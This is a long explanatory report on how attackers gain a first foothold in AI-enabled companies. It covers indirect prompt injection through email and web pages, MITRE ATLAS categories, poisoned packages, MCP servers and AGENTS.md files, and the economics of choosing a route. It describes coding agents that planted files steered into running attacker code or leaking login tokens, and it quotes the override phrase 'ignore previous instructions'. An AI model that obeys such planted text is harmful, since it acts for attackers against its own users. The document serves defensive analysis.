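# How attackers first get into AI-enabled systems: web pages, documents, tools and supply chains compared

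## What counts as a first foothold in an AI-enabled system

Initial access is the stage of a cyberattack at which an outsider first gains a usable position inside someone else's systems. Later steps, such as copying files or demanding a ransom, depend on it. For a long time, that position meant either running a program on one of the target's machines or signing in with an account that belonged to someone there. Language models add another possibility, because a model that reads text from outside an organisation and has permissions inside it can end up acting for whoever wrote the text.

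A first foothold is the first point at which an attacker can run code, use an account or steer a model inside the target's environment. The entry route is the channel that leads there, such as a web page, a document, an installed tool or a stolen password. Publishing a malicious package or web page is only preparation, and gives an attacker no foothold until somebody installs the package or opens the page. Ordinary use of a public service does not count either. Someone who coaxes a shop's chatbot into rude answers has reached a model, but has no foothold inside the shop unless the chatbot can act on the shop's internal systems.

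### An example company

The routes are easier to compare against a single target. The example here is a hypothetical company of about three hundred people that sells accounting software to small businesses and uses AI in four places.

An email assistant works in every employee's mailbox, calendar and shared drive. It summarises messages, drafts replies and sends routine ones without asking. The sales and purchasing staff also have a browsing agent, which opens websites, compares suppliers and fills in forms. Both are agents, meaning programs in which a language model reads information and takes actions through tools. A tool is any function the model can call, such as sending a message or running a command.

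The developers have coding agents on their own machines. These agents read and edit source code, run commands and install whatever software packages a task needs. Developers extend them by connecting MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to an agent through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. They also add skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to learn a task. People download packages, models, MCP servers and skills from public catalogues called registries.

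Finally, the company has a model server. It downloaded a model from a registry and runs it on its own hardware so that customers' financial records do not go to an outside AI provider.

| Part of the company | Outside text that reaches it | Outside software it depends on | Accounts and permissions within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | Messages, attachments and invitations from anyone who has an address; shared documents | The vendor's service and its connectors | The employee's mail, calendar and files |
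| Browsing agent | Every page it opens, including comments that strangers left on reputable sites | The browser and its extensions | Websites where the employee has signed in |
| Coding agents | Public code, documentation, bug reports, results from tools | Packages, MCP servers, skills | Source code, cloud keys, the developer's command line |
| Model server | Customers' documents, passed on by the company's applications | The model file, the serving software, the container image (a packaged copy of a program with all it needs to run) | Administrator accounts, API keys, customer records |

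The last column of the table shows the permissions an attacker starts with after getting in at each row. The coding agents stand out because they combine a command line with a lot of outside text and software.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

A language model takes in one sequence of text and predicts what should follow. When an employee asks an email assistant for a summary, the application builds that sequence from the vendor's standing instructions, the employee's request and the messages. It puts markers between these pieces, and AI developers train their models to give more weight to the vendor's and the user's words than to the material the model is processing. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and the weighting is a tendency learned in training that no separate mechanism enforces.

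A language model receives commands and data through the same channel. It has to infer from the text which sentences are requests and which are material, and it can get this wrong because nothing in the text reliably marks who wrote which part. A well-built database avoids this problem by letting a program send a command through one channel and a customer's name through another. The database then treats the name as data, whatever characters it contains.

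Indirect prompt injection takes advantage of this. The attacker places instructions in content that a model will read, so that the model acts for the attacker instead of its user. Against the example company, the attacker might send an ordinary-looking email that contains a passage meant for the assistant, which requires only an employee's address. When the employee later asks for a summary of the inbox, the application copies the email into the model's input if the request covers it. The model must then treat the passage as a genuine instruction, which its training and any filters may prevent. If it does, it calls a tool, for instance to forward a file. The call succeeds only if the assistant has permission to forward files and nobody has to approve the action. The attack fails if any of these conditions is not met. The company has the most control over permissions and approvals, since it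 decides what the assistant may do.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out early on that once an application retrieves outside material, an attacker can remotely reach other people's sessions. Previous work on prompt injection had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user, trying to get round a chatbot's restrictions. Greshake and colleagues described passive delivery through web pages, social media posts and code repositories that a model later retrieves, active delivery by email, and tricking users into pasting the malicious text themselves. They demonstrated attacks on the GPT-4 version of Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion systems and on test applications of their own. In one attack, Bing Chat, running in a browser sidebar, followed instructions on the open page that the user could not see.

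"Not What You've Signed Up For" (2023) compared processing untrusted text to executing arbitrary code. The comparison conveys the possible damage well but overstates how reliably an attack works. A processor carries out an instruction every time, whereas a model follows a planted instruction in only a share of attempts. That share, called the attack success rate, varies with the model, the wording and the safeguards. The paper's demonstrations used systems from early 2023, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds against the models of 2026.

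### Code, accounts and steered models

Suppose a coding agent installs a package in which the author has hidden a malicious program. The program runs on the developer's laptop with the developer's permissions. The attacker has gained a foothold by running code, which leaves traces that security software can examine, such as a new process, a file on the disk, and perhaps a connection to an unfamiliar address.

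An attacker may obtain an administrator's password for the model server, or find one of the company's API keys in a public code repository. API keys are secret strings that let one program use another's services. The attacker can then sign in without running a hostile program, and the log shows a valid login, though possibly at an unusual hour or from an unusual place.

In the email example, the attacker does neither. The company's own assistant carries out the attack, through an account the company issued and over connections it allows. The attacker needs no malware because the assistant is already a running program with permissions and a way to send data out, which malware would otherwise have to establish. Malware scanners look for dangerous files and programs, so they aren't designed to catch instructions written in plain English. Greshake and colleagues also observed that prompt injection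 takes less technical skill, less knowledge of machine learning and less money than earlier attacks that planted backdoors in language models.

A steered model gives the attacker a weaker position in some respects. The attacker can use only the agent's tools and often cannot see what happened. Control may also end with the conversation, but *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American research non-profit MITRE, lists ways to make it last. For example, the attacker can have the assistant save the planted instructions in its memory so that they carry over into later sessions.

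An attacker who can steer an agent can also run code if the agent has a tool that executes commands, as coding agents do by design. According to MITRE, an attacker who controls an agent on a local machine gains effectively the same level of access as the agent, which can amount to complete control of the machine. An attacker can also run code less directly through a browsing agent, if a deceptive page leads the agent to copy code and run it on the user's computer.

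A foothold in an agent becomes account access when the agent can reach credentials. Employees leave passwords in shared documents, code repositories, chat channels and notes, where an agent with access can find them. MITRE also notes that agents' own configuration files frequently contain API keys. An attacker with a working key can sign in directly, without the model. Deleting the original email then achieves little, and the company has to replace every credential the agent could have read.

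An attack can cause harm without this conversion. An email assistant without access to a command line or passwords can still send a confidential contract to a stranger. The order can also be reversed: an attacker who starts with a stolen account may use it to rewrite an agent's configuration and steer the agent from then on. In that case, the account is the first foothold, and steering the agent is a later step.

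### How MITRE ATLAS divides initial access

ATLAS is organized like ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer networks. Its "tactics" are an attacker's aims at each stage, and its "techniques" are ways to achieve them. One tactic is initial access, to which MITRE assigns seven techniques in the 2026.07 release of the ATLAS data file. Two of those techniques have sub-entries. In the table below, the first two columns follow the data file, and the other two show the corresponding entry routes and kinds of foothold.

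| ATLAS technique | What it covers | Entry route | Usual first foothold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive-by compromise (AML.T0078) | A person visits a hostile page, or an agent retrieves it | Web pages | A steered model, or code if the page attacks the browser |
| Prompt infiltration via public-facing application (AML.T0093) | Planted instructions arrive through email, shared documents or support tickets | Documents, email and records | A steered model |
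| Phishing (AML.T0052) | A message or call deceives a person | Email to staff; stolen credentials | An account, or code |
| AI supply chain compromise (AML.T0010) | Tampering with hardware, software, data, models, container registries or agent tools | Tools and skills; packages, models and training data | Code or a steered model |
| Exploit public-facing application (AML.T0049) | An attack on a weakness in an internet-facing system | Exposed servers | Code |
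| Valid accounts (AML.T0012) | Use of existing passwords or API keys | Stolen credentials; connected vendors | An account |
| Evade AI model (AML.T0015) | Among other things, deepfakes that pass an AI-based identity check | No separate route | An account |

MITRE's *Drive-by Compromise* extends a term from the era of malicious websites to cover both a user who visits a site during normal browsing and an agent that retrieves information on a user's behalf. These cases differ for a defender because an up-to-date browser may protect an employee from hostile code but does not stop an agent from reading hostile text. D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences, repeats this definition and the one in MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Compromise*. It matches attacks to countermeasures through the digital objects they touch, such as files or network traffic, but lists no such objects for either technique.

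Supply chain compromise is the broadest of the seven, and the foothold it gives depends on what was compromised. A tampered package or model file can run code as soon as somebody loads it. A tampered MCP server can do the same, or it can steer the agent with a misleading description and no hostile code. Poisoned training data may not give the attacker an immediate foothold, and MITRE acknowledges that some of these attacks need a second means of access to succeed.

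MITRE does not list prompt injection (AML.T0051) by name under Initial Access. It puts it under Execution, the tactic for running malicious code, although the entry describes it as a possible means of initial access. This makes some sense, because a web page or an email delivers the planted text, and the injection happens when the model acts on it. A full description of the email attack therefore takes two entries, one for the arrival and one for the effect.

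Other ATLAS entries also overlap, and MITRE explains several of the boundaries in its notes on poisoned data and poisoned tools. Suppose a coding agent retrieves planted instructions through one of its tools. If the attacker submitted them in a ticket to the company's public help desk, the case counts as data poisoning and may also count as prompt infiltration. If they came directly from the attacker's own website, it may be a drive-by compromise. If the tool itself is malicious and inserted them into its answer, it is tool poisoning. A package that claims to be an agent tool but only delivers conventional malware may fit better under ordinary supply-chain compromise. Email is similarly ambiguous because one message can contain a link meant for the employee and a hidden passage meant for the assistant. Two analysts could therefore classify the same incident differently, and counts by ATLAS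 entry may not match counts by entry route.

None of the seven entries specifically covers connected vendors. If an attacker breaks into the email assistant's supplier and uses the supplier's access to the example company's mailboxes, the closest entry is valid accounts, or supply chain compromise if the attacker altered the product.

MITRE also labels each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized. Supply chain compromise, valid accounts, phishing and the exploitation of public-facing applications are labeled "realized", while drive-by compromise and prompt infiltration are only "demonstrated". This hints that the newer routes have less recorded use in real attacks, but the labels are rough. Deepfake-assisted phishing has the lowest label, "feasible", even though its entry cites a series of actual frauds. The labels also don't measure frequency, so a technique with one known victim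 can have the same label as one with thousands.

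## How attackers choose between entry routes

ATLAS lists ways into an AI-enabled organisation but does not explain why an attacker would prefer one over another. For attackers who want money, the choice comes down to expected profit. A route is worth

N × (s × g − c) − F

where N is the number of targets the attack reaches, s is the share of them on which it succeeds, and g is the average gain from a success. The attacker pays c for every target, whether or not the attack works, and pays F once to set the attack up.

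### What the terms mean for AI systems

For a web page with hidden instructions for agents, N is the number of visits by agents, since human visitors never see the text. For a package, N is the number of installations. For a planted email, it is the number of mailboxes where an assistant reads the email.

The success rate s depends on every condition that must hold between arrival and foothold. A malicious package can run its code on most machines that install it, so s can be high. Planted instructions must meet more conditions, as in the earlier email example. Researchers often measure attack success rates on agents that have the tools the attack needs. Many agents lack those tools, so s is lower than the published rates.

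SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a real page of this kind, found by the security firm Zscaler. The page offered a Python library and contained hidden instructions for agents to pay a licence fee in cryptocurrency. Zscaler ran a test agent with browsing and payment tools on 26 language models, and the agent paid with four of them. The fee was only a few dollars, and a Zscaler director suspected that the attacker had kept it small to stay within agents' spending limits. If so, the attacker accepted a low g to keep s up. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount on the page, so there is no sign that a real agent paid.

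The gain g is often smaller than the access suggests. Herley (2016) pointed out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen bank password still has to recruit someone to pass the money on. Stolen API keys for AI services are easier to use. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) describes MONST3R-AI, a hacking tool for sale on a criminal forum. The buyer enters stolen keys and a list of targets, and the keys' owners pay for the AI model that does the scanning. But a stolen key probably doesn't sell for much, because one reseller already offers access to models at around ten cents per million tokens (short pieces of text, usually a word or part of one).

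The cost per target, c, includes anything that grows with the number of victims, such as researching a company or telephoning its staff. The fixed cost, F, includes writing the malware, renting servers and building up a publisher account that looks trustworthy.

The formula leaves out time and the risk of arrest. It also gives a one-in-ten chance of $500,000 the same value as a certain $50,000, though few people would value them equally.

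### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. The last column gives the success rate at which each route only breaks even.

| Route | N | s | g | c | F | Value | Break-even s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped web page | 100,000 | 0.0001 | $50 | $0 | $200 | $300 | 0.00004 |
| Trojaned package | 5,000 | 0.3 | $20 | $0 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 0.1 |
| One tailored document | 1 | 0.1 | $500,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $45,000 | 0.01 |

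The web page succeeds ten times at $50 each, which brings in $500 and leaves $300 after costs. The package succeeds 1,500 times and brings in $30,000. The tailored document has the highest expected value, but not every attacker would choose it, because nine times out of ten the attacker loses $5,000 and gets nothing. The attacker also has to know of a company where half a million dollars is within reach, and then find another one to repeat the attack, whereas anyone with $200 can put up the web page.

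If registries started to catch malicious packages sooner and the package's success rate fell from 0.3 to 0.1, it would succeed 500 times and bring in $10,000. That is what it cost to prepare, so its value would be zero. Attackers who can research a company would move to tailored documents. Those who can't might put up web pages, which are cheap to prepare but earn little. Others would stay with packages and try to improve another term, for instance by stealing cloud keys worth $40 per victim, which would raise the package's value to $10,000.

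An attacker who has already spent the $10,000 has no reason to stop, because every further success is pure gain. A new defence therefore discourages attackers who have not yet spent the money sooner than those who have.

### Scale against targeting

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) examined the economics of this choice before AI agents existed, by comparing two imaginary attackers. Carl's attacks are scalable, meaning that doubling his targets adds very little to his costs. Klara's attacks take effort for each target, so doubling her targets doubles her costs. For the same budget, Carl reaches far more people. Klara can match his revenue only if her advantage in success rate, multiplied by her advantage in gain per victim, is at least as large as his advantage in reach.

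In the invented example, the web page reaches 100,000 times as many targets as the document, but the document's success rate is 1,000 times higher and its gain is 10,000 times higher. Together, these give the document a ten-million-fold advantage per target, which outweighs the web page's greater reach. If the document's gain were only $50, like the web page's, it would bring in $5 on average and cost $5,000.

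Herley concluded that a higher success rate alone rarely justifies the effort of targeting. In an experiment he cites, generic phishing emails succeeded against 16 percent of recipients and personalised ones against 72 percent. That 4.5-fold improvement is little help to an attacker who reaches 100,000 times fewer people. A targeted attacker needs victims who are worth much more than average, and must be able to recognise them. Most people therefore escape targeted attacks even if they neglect security. "Most users never see most attacks," Herley said in a talk reported in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010).

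Good victims are hard to recognise. In his later paper, Herley treated the task as a classification problem. Suppose that one company in 10,000 is viable, meaning that the attack would work there and pay off. With the document's invented figures, the attacker needs about one success in every hundred attempts to cover costs. The attacker must then find some outward sign about 100 times more common among viable companies than among the rest. The example company's website shows that it handles other businesses' financial records, but not whether the email assistant can send files without approval.

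Trapped pages, mass emails and malicious packages are scalable, so on Herley's theory nearly every organisation that uses agents should expect to meet them. Tailored documents should be rare and aimed at organisations with obvious value. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into giving up access, looks like a counterexample. It takes a live conversation with each victim, but it was the second most common way in among the 2025 intrusions covered by *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response company Mandiant. The theory can accommodate this if the gain is large enough. Mandiant's clients are probably worth more to an attacker than the average internet user, so one would expect to see targeted attacks among them.

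### Why attackers keep using old methods

Herley's comparison barely covers when attackers adopt new methods. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) addressed this for exploits, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*. They assumed that attackers won't develop a new exploit while the old one still gives a satisfactory return. Developing an exploit takes a lot of work and maintaining it takes almost none, so the decision depends mainly on the initial work.

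In their model, the number of computers still vulnerable to an exploit after time t is N × θ × e^(−λt), where N is the total number of computers, θ is the share that had the flaw at the start and λ is the rate at which owners fix it. As that number shrinks, attackers earn less from the old exploit, until developing a new one is worth the cost. They switch later if the new exploit is expensive to develop, and sooner if they earn more from each victim or if the new exploit reaches many computers that the old one could not.

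Allodi and colleagues tested this on records of attacks against more than a million computers that ran Symantec's security software. About 800 days passed before a computer was as likely to face an attack on a new flaw as another attack on the old one. An earlier paper, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), had found that an exploit lasts about two years before another replaces it. Allodi and colleagues could not observe when attackers decided to switch, so they used the time between attacks as a stand-in. Their data also ends in 2013, and the theory covers only mass attackers, who mostly take their exploits from a shared pool. Better-resourced groups move much faster. Kutscher estimates that in 2025 exploitation began, on average, seven days before a patch was available.

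For AI systems, the theory predicts a long delay between the first demonstration of a technique and its widespread use. Prompt injection has fit that prediction so far. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the technique against real products in 2023, but three years later, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* found that criminals were attacking AI systems less than many security leaders had expected. Proofpoint speculated that criminals have too little reason to change while deceiving people still works so well.

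A campaign called FakeGit used about 7,600 fraudulent repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub to spread malware called SmartLoader, according to Help Net Security. More than 800 of them posed as AI skills or MCP servers, which got them into public AI registries. The attacker used the same malware and distribution method for AI tools as for the other bait, so this new opportunity probably took little extra setup, which would appeal to a work-averse attacker.

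It is less clear how the theory applies to the wording of an injection. An AI vendor can update a model or filter for all its customers at once, whereas owners of ordinary software install patches over months. A wording that works today may fail everywhere tomorrow, which makes developing it a poor use of an attacker's time. But a new wording may take only an afternoon to write, in which case even a short period of use would justify the work.

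### What happens when a defender closes a route

In *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009), Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore model the same contest from the defender's side. The defender faces several possible attacks and is unsure which is cheapest for the attacker. The attacker takes the cheapest open route, the defender learns from the attack and closes that route, and the attacker moves on to the next cheapest. A defender who is uncertain enough may do better to leave some routes open at first and spend money where attacks occur.

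Mandiant recorded a shift of this kind. According to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), email phishing accounted for 6 percent of intrusions in 2025, down from 22 percent in 2022. Kutscher attributes the fall to better automated filters and says attackers responded by moving to voice phishing. The model suggests that strict controls on packages at the example company would push some attackers towards skills and MCP servers, which also bring outside code onto developers' machines.

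Waiting for attacks works only if the defender notices them, and attacks through AI agents can be hard to notice because an assistant steered by an attacker still uses its own account and permitted connections. The company might not learn that a route was open until long after someone had used it.

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Herley and Dinei Florêncio disputed that the weakest link determines the outcome for most internet users. An attacker who targets a million people at once has to make a profit across all of them, so the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's defences. Knowing the name of someone's dog might get an attacker into that person's bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than it brings in.

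The two models apply to different attackers. Someone who has already chosen the example company will look for its weakest point, as Böhme and Moore assume, while a mass attacker will look for a weakness that many companies share. AI may make such weaknesses more common, because thousands of organisations use assistants built on the same few language models. An injection that works on one customer of an email assistant has a good chance of working on others with similar settings. But if the vendor blocks the injection, it stops working on all of them at once.

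### Attackers with other motives

Only some attackers are motivated by profit. *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that roughly two-fifths of the groups Mandiant observed in its 2025 investigations were financially motivated. Espionage groups made up 16 percent, twice their share in 2024.

A spy usually starts with the target and then looks for a way in, so N may be one from the beginning. The gain is information, and a government may pay far more for it than a criminal could earn by selling it. Spies also care more about staying hidden. The median espionage intrusion in Mandiant's data went undetected for 122 days, compared with 14 days for all intrusions. Kutscher describes espionage groups that choose routers and other network devices because security software often can't monitor them. An AI assistant that reads a director's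 mail every day and keeps few logs would have a similar appeal.

Some attackers are experimenting. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) covers searches of the public web by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Many of the planted instructions they found were pranks, such as telling an agent to tweet like a bird. Forcepoint also found one instruction on many sites that may have been a test to see which AI systems would respond. An attacker learns from such a test what s would be in a later attack, although the test itself earns nothing and so looks pointless in the formula.

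Attackers can also be motivated by prestige instead of money. Allodi and colleagues allow for this by not specifying the unit of the attacker's revenue, and they mention praise on hacker forums as one possibility. An attacker who wants recognition may need only a screenshot of a famous company's assistant misbehaving. That attacker doesn't have to turn access into cash, which is the hard step that holds back the criminals Herley describes.

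### The trade in ready-made access

Criminals can also split that work between groups, with one gaining the foothold and passing it to another, which steals data or demands a ransom. Help Net Security reports that this happened in 9 percent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4 percent in 2022. An earlier compromise was the most common way in for ransomware attacks, accounting for 30 percent of cases, which Kutscher notes is double the 2024 share.

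The median time between first access and the hand-off to the second group also fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the first group now often installs the second group's malware or connection during the initial infection. The two groups arrange this beforehand, so they don't need a sale on a criminal forum.

Even after a short hand-off, the second group may not act at once. In one 2025 case, a group that spreads fake software updates through drive-by downloads infected a computer, and a ransomware group began working on it about 70 minutes later. The ransomware group later destroyed the victim's backups and encrypted its servers.

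This division of labour changes the formula for both sides. For the group that breaks in, g is whatever its partner pays, so it can concentrate on reaching many computers cheaply and doesn't need to know what any of them is worth. The payments can be tiny. Herley cites an older market in which infected machines in developed countries sold for about $100 to $180 per thousand. The partner pays for access instead of bearing the cost of breaking in, and can pick out the few victims worth a ransom, so a web page that earns almost nothing from most visitors can still lead to an attack worth millions.

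The hand-off data covers ordinary intrusions. Control of a model is harder to pass on than a password or an API key, because it may end with the conversation. If attackers start using prompt injection to gain access they can sell, they will probably use it first to make agents reveal credentials, which already have buyers.

### Criminal investment in prompt injection

In July 2026, Proofpoint reported that sellers on closed criminal forums were advertising tools for indirect prompt injection. The tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions, and subscriptions start at around $150 a month. Press reports in August, such as Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), drew on the same research, so they don't add independent evidence.

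With a subscription, an attacker pays a small monthly fee instead of the fixed cost of developing an attack. If each success brings in $50, as assumed for the trapped web page, three a month would cover the fee. But the advertisements only show that sellers expect customers. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and doubts that an agent would process the instructions in one of the PDF files as the seller intended.

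Forum discussions suggest the same. Help Net Security reports that the security company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol rose by 67 percent. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49 percent, partly because of police action and moves to private channels. The rise in mentions of agents is weak evidence of attacks on them, just as the fall in mentions of ransomware is weak evidence that ransomware attacks halved.

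Criminals have already put more effort into malicious tools. Besides FakeGit, the security company ESET identified a big rise in suspicious and malicious AI toolsets, according to *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026). These attacks can deliver conventional malware, and criminals already have the software and partners for that.

### How automation lowers the costs

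Attackers also use AI, which reduces both c and F. The effect on c is easiest to see in personalised email. Herley's 2010 analysis used a spam campaign that had sent 350 million messages and earned about $2,800. Even if personalisation made the messages 4.5 times as successful, it would be profitable only if it added less than about $0.00002 to the cost of each one, which is too little to pay a human writer. At ten cents per million tokens, however, $0.00002 buys 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Researching each recipient would cost extra, but the writing is now cheap enough to do at scale.

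This could affect targets of middling value most. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of gaining $20,000, again an invented figure, from a company. The attempt brings in $2,000 on average, so an attacker who spends $5,000 on research and preparation loses an average of $3,000. If automation cuts that spending to $500, the same attempt makes an average profit of $1,500. Companies the size of the example firm, which have so far been too small to be worth attacking, would then become profitable targets.

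Cheaper attempts also make it less important to choose victims well. If one company in 10,000 is viable and a successful attack could gain $500,000, an attacker who spends $50 per attempt could pick companies at random and still break even, so Herley's classification problem would disappear. Attackers who use stolen API keys, as MONST3R-AI's buyers do, already spend less per attempt because someone else pays for the model. The tool's seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 scanned machines, but Bitsight could not verify this.

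The fixed cost falls when a model helps write the malware, web page or exploit. Allodi and colleagues note that if exploits cost nothing to develop, their work-averse attacker would become the all-powerful one of older security theory, who might use any flaw at any time. In the invented example, the package that became worthless at a success rate of 0.1 would be worth $8,000 if it cost $2,000 to prepare instead of $10,000.

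Criminals have not come close to that yet. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that they use AI mainly to speed up routine work and are less interested in fully autonomous hacking than many expected. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, found that unskilled users produced tools that technically worked but had few functions and were hard to improve, while skilled users achieved far more. AI would therefore lower F most for people who could already build attacks. Some of the others are trying to hire people with the skills they lack. Sophos, another security company, has seen more job offers for AI specialists on criminal forums since January 2026, although only a limited number of criminals use generative AI in their toolkits.

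AI agents have also started to choose entry routes. Some took supply-chain routes during tests in 2026, according to a July disclosure by Anthropic and a September report by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent trying to complete a task is not seeking profit, so theories about criminals' profits may predict its behaviour poorly.

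## Web pages that agents and their users visit

An attacker can use a visit to a web page to gain initial access in four ways. The page's text may steer a browsing agent, its code may reach a developer tool on the visitor's machine, the page may save a file that a coding agent later treats as instructions, or the page may trick a person into installing malware. Each attack depends on different conditions, so a defence against one often gives no protection against the others.

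### Text that steers a browsing agent

Suppose an employee in purchasing asks the example company's browsing agent to compare three suppliers. The agent reads a page, as text or as a screenshot, and passes it to the model. The model chooses a click, a search or a form entry, and the agent carries it out. This loop repeats with the next page.

A planted instruction can work only if the agent opens the page during a task and the software that prepares the page for the model leaves the instruction in. The remaining conditions are the same as in the email example, except that what the agent can access depends largely on which websites the employee is signed in to.

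An attacker can use a page that someone else owns. *MUZZLE*, a study of browsing agents by Syros, Rose and colleagues from Northeastern University and Mozilla, assumes an attacker with an ordinary user's rights, who can post comments, edit a profile page or send messages. Such an attacker would need only to post a product review on a reputable shop's website.

Browsers protect people from hostile pages largely by preventing code on one site from reading what another site shows the same user. A browsing agent gets around this protection because it reads both sites in the user's own session and can carry information between them by clicking and typing. Syros and colleagues add that warnings and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs) also depend on a human being at the keyboard. An agent can therefore do harm even when every browser control works as designed.

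### Pages that reach a tool on the visitor's own machine

Developers often run servers on their own computers to test software. Other machines normally can't reach such a server, so it may not require a password. But the developer's browser runs on the same machine, so code in a hostile page the developer opens can make the browser send requests to the server. If the server doesn't check where requests come from, the attacker can use any function it offers.

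CVE-2025-49596 is a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers. The Inspector has to start other programs to do its job, and versions before 0.14.1 did so without authenticating the request. A web page could therefore run commands on the developer's laptop.

This attack can work without a language model making a mistake. The developer must be running a vulnerable version during the visit, and the browser must let the request through. These conditions protect the example company's sales staff completely and its developers most of the time. An update also removes the flaw permanently, whereas no update so far has completely stopped models from following planted text.

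### Instruction files in the Downloads folder

Many coding agents look for an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md, in the folder where they start. Developers use it to explain how a project works and how to run its tests. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that agents trust these files by design. Anyone who can put such a file in the right folder can therefore give the agent instructions.

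In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported that it had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a malicious package called function-color. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file that looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. The file was in the Downloads folder, where a website can save files without the user clicking anything or giving permission.

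Forever's researchers then built a test page that saved the file when the visitor left the page, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but a text file does not trigger that check. For the attack to work, the user must then start a coding agent in the Downloads folder. The file targeted OpenAI's Codex, which must also trust the folder, as it does once the user has worked there.

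When these conditions held, Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90 percent of Forever's attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real malware only once, on an isolated virtual machine. Before it installed the package, Codex changed its own settings for the whole computer. Every later session ran the attacker's command, even in an unrelated project, and deleting the file from Downloads would not stop this.

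Anthropic's Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers had to write a different file for it. This file presented a settings change as the company's internal gateway. The change sent Claude Code's requests to the researchers' server, along with the user's login token, which was enough to take over the account. Help Net Security reports that this step succeeded about 50 percent of the time. Code ran within the same session in only about a fifth of tests. Mynavi News instead gives 50 percent as the success rate for running remote code.

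TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* notes that the researchers could not determine how the customer's file had arrived. They assume that a website, probably a compromised one, saved it through the browser. Forever has shown that a web page could deliver a hostile instruction file like the one it found on the customer's machine, but not that this file arrived that way.

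Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that, in Forever's own data, half of its customers made the mistake of starting an agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and that they had started Claude Code there more than 1,300 times. Forever sells protection for agents, so its customers may use them more heavily than most companies do.

In Forever's view, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a bug to fix, because the agents do what their makers intended. OpenAI had earlier considered a related attack by NVIDIA's testers, in which a malicious software package wrote the AGENTS.md file, and concluded that the file added little risk because an attacker whose package is already running has other ways to do damage. That argument does not apply to the Downloads folder, because a website that can only save a text file gains a foothold only through the agent.

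Google Cloud provides some independent evidence that attackers plant files of this type. It describes a configuration file in a folder labelled as a coding challenge. Opening the folder in a code editor led to the download of a hidden program. Antivirus engines missed the file for several days, but a Mandiant analyst confirmed that it was malicious. The victim received a whole project folder, so the case is evidence that attackers use trusted files, but not that they deliver them through web pages.

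### Fake download pages for AI tools

An attacker can also use AI purely as bait. They copy the website of a popular assistant, bring people there through an advertisement or a search result, and offer an installer that contains malware. The attack works only if an employee believes the page and runs the program, and the laptop allows software the company hasn't approved.

This method predates AI products, so the usual defences apply. But AI products suit it well because new ones appear every few weeks, often from companies that staff have never heard of, so few people know their genuine addresses.

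A legitimate web page can also send agents to the wrong place for software. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which summarises the site for AI systems. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes a check of 6,214 domains belonging to large companies and defence contractors. On 120 of them, these files pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and put up packages that reported back when installed. Within an hour, they received a signal from inside a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. The agents were following incorrect documentation that the websites' owners had published without hostile intent, and no model had to confuse data with instructions.

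### How many pages carry planted instructions

Researchers have counted only the first of these mechanisms on a large scale, because they can search archived pages for text addressed to machines. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases similar to "ignore previous instructions". The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

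The phrases alone are weak evidence of an attack, because articles about prompt injection contain them too. The researchers reviewed the matches, labelling similar ones in groups, and kept 12,075 of the 27,860 in Common Crawl. They found another 3,312 through Shodan and Censys, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, for a total of 15,387. They searched those two services by phrase, so only the Common Crawl figures can be used to estimate prevalence.

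In Common Crawl, the confirmed instructions were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. An agent that opened a thousand random pages a day would encounter one roughly every four months, but real agents don't browse at random. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular websites, though even some popular job-listing sites and shopping sites, where a purchasing agent spends much of its time, had raised rates.

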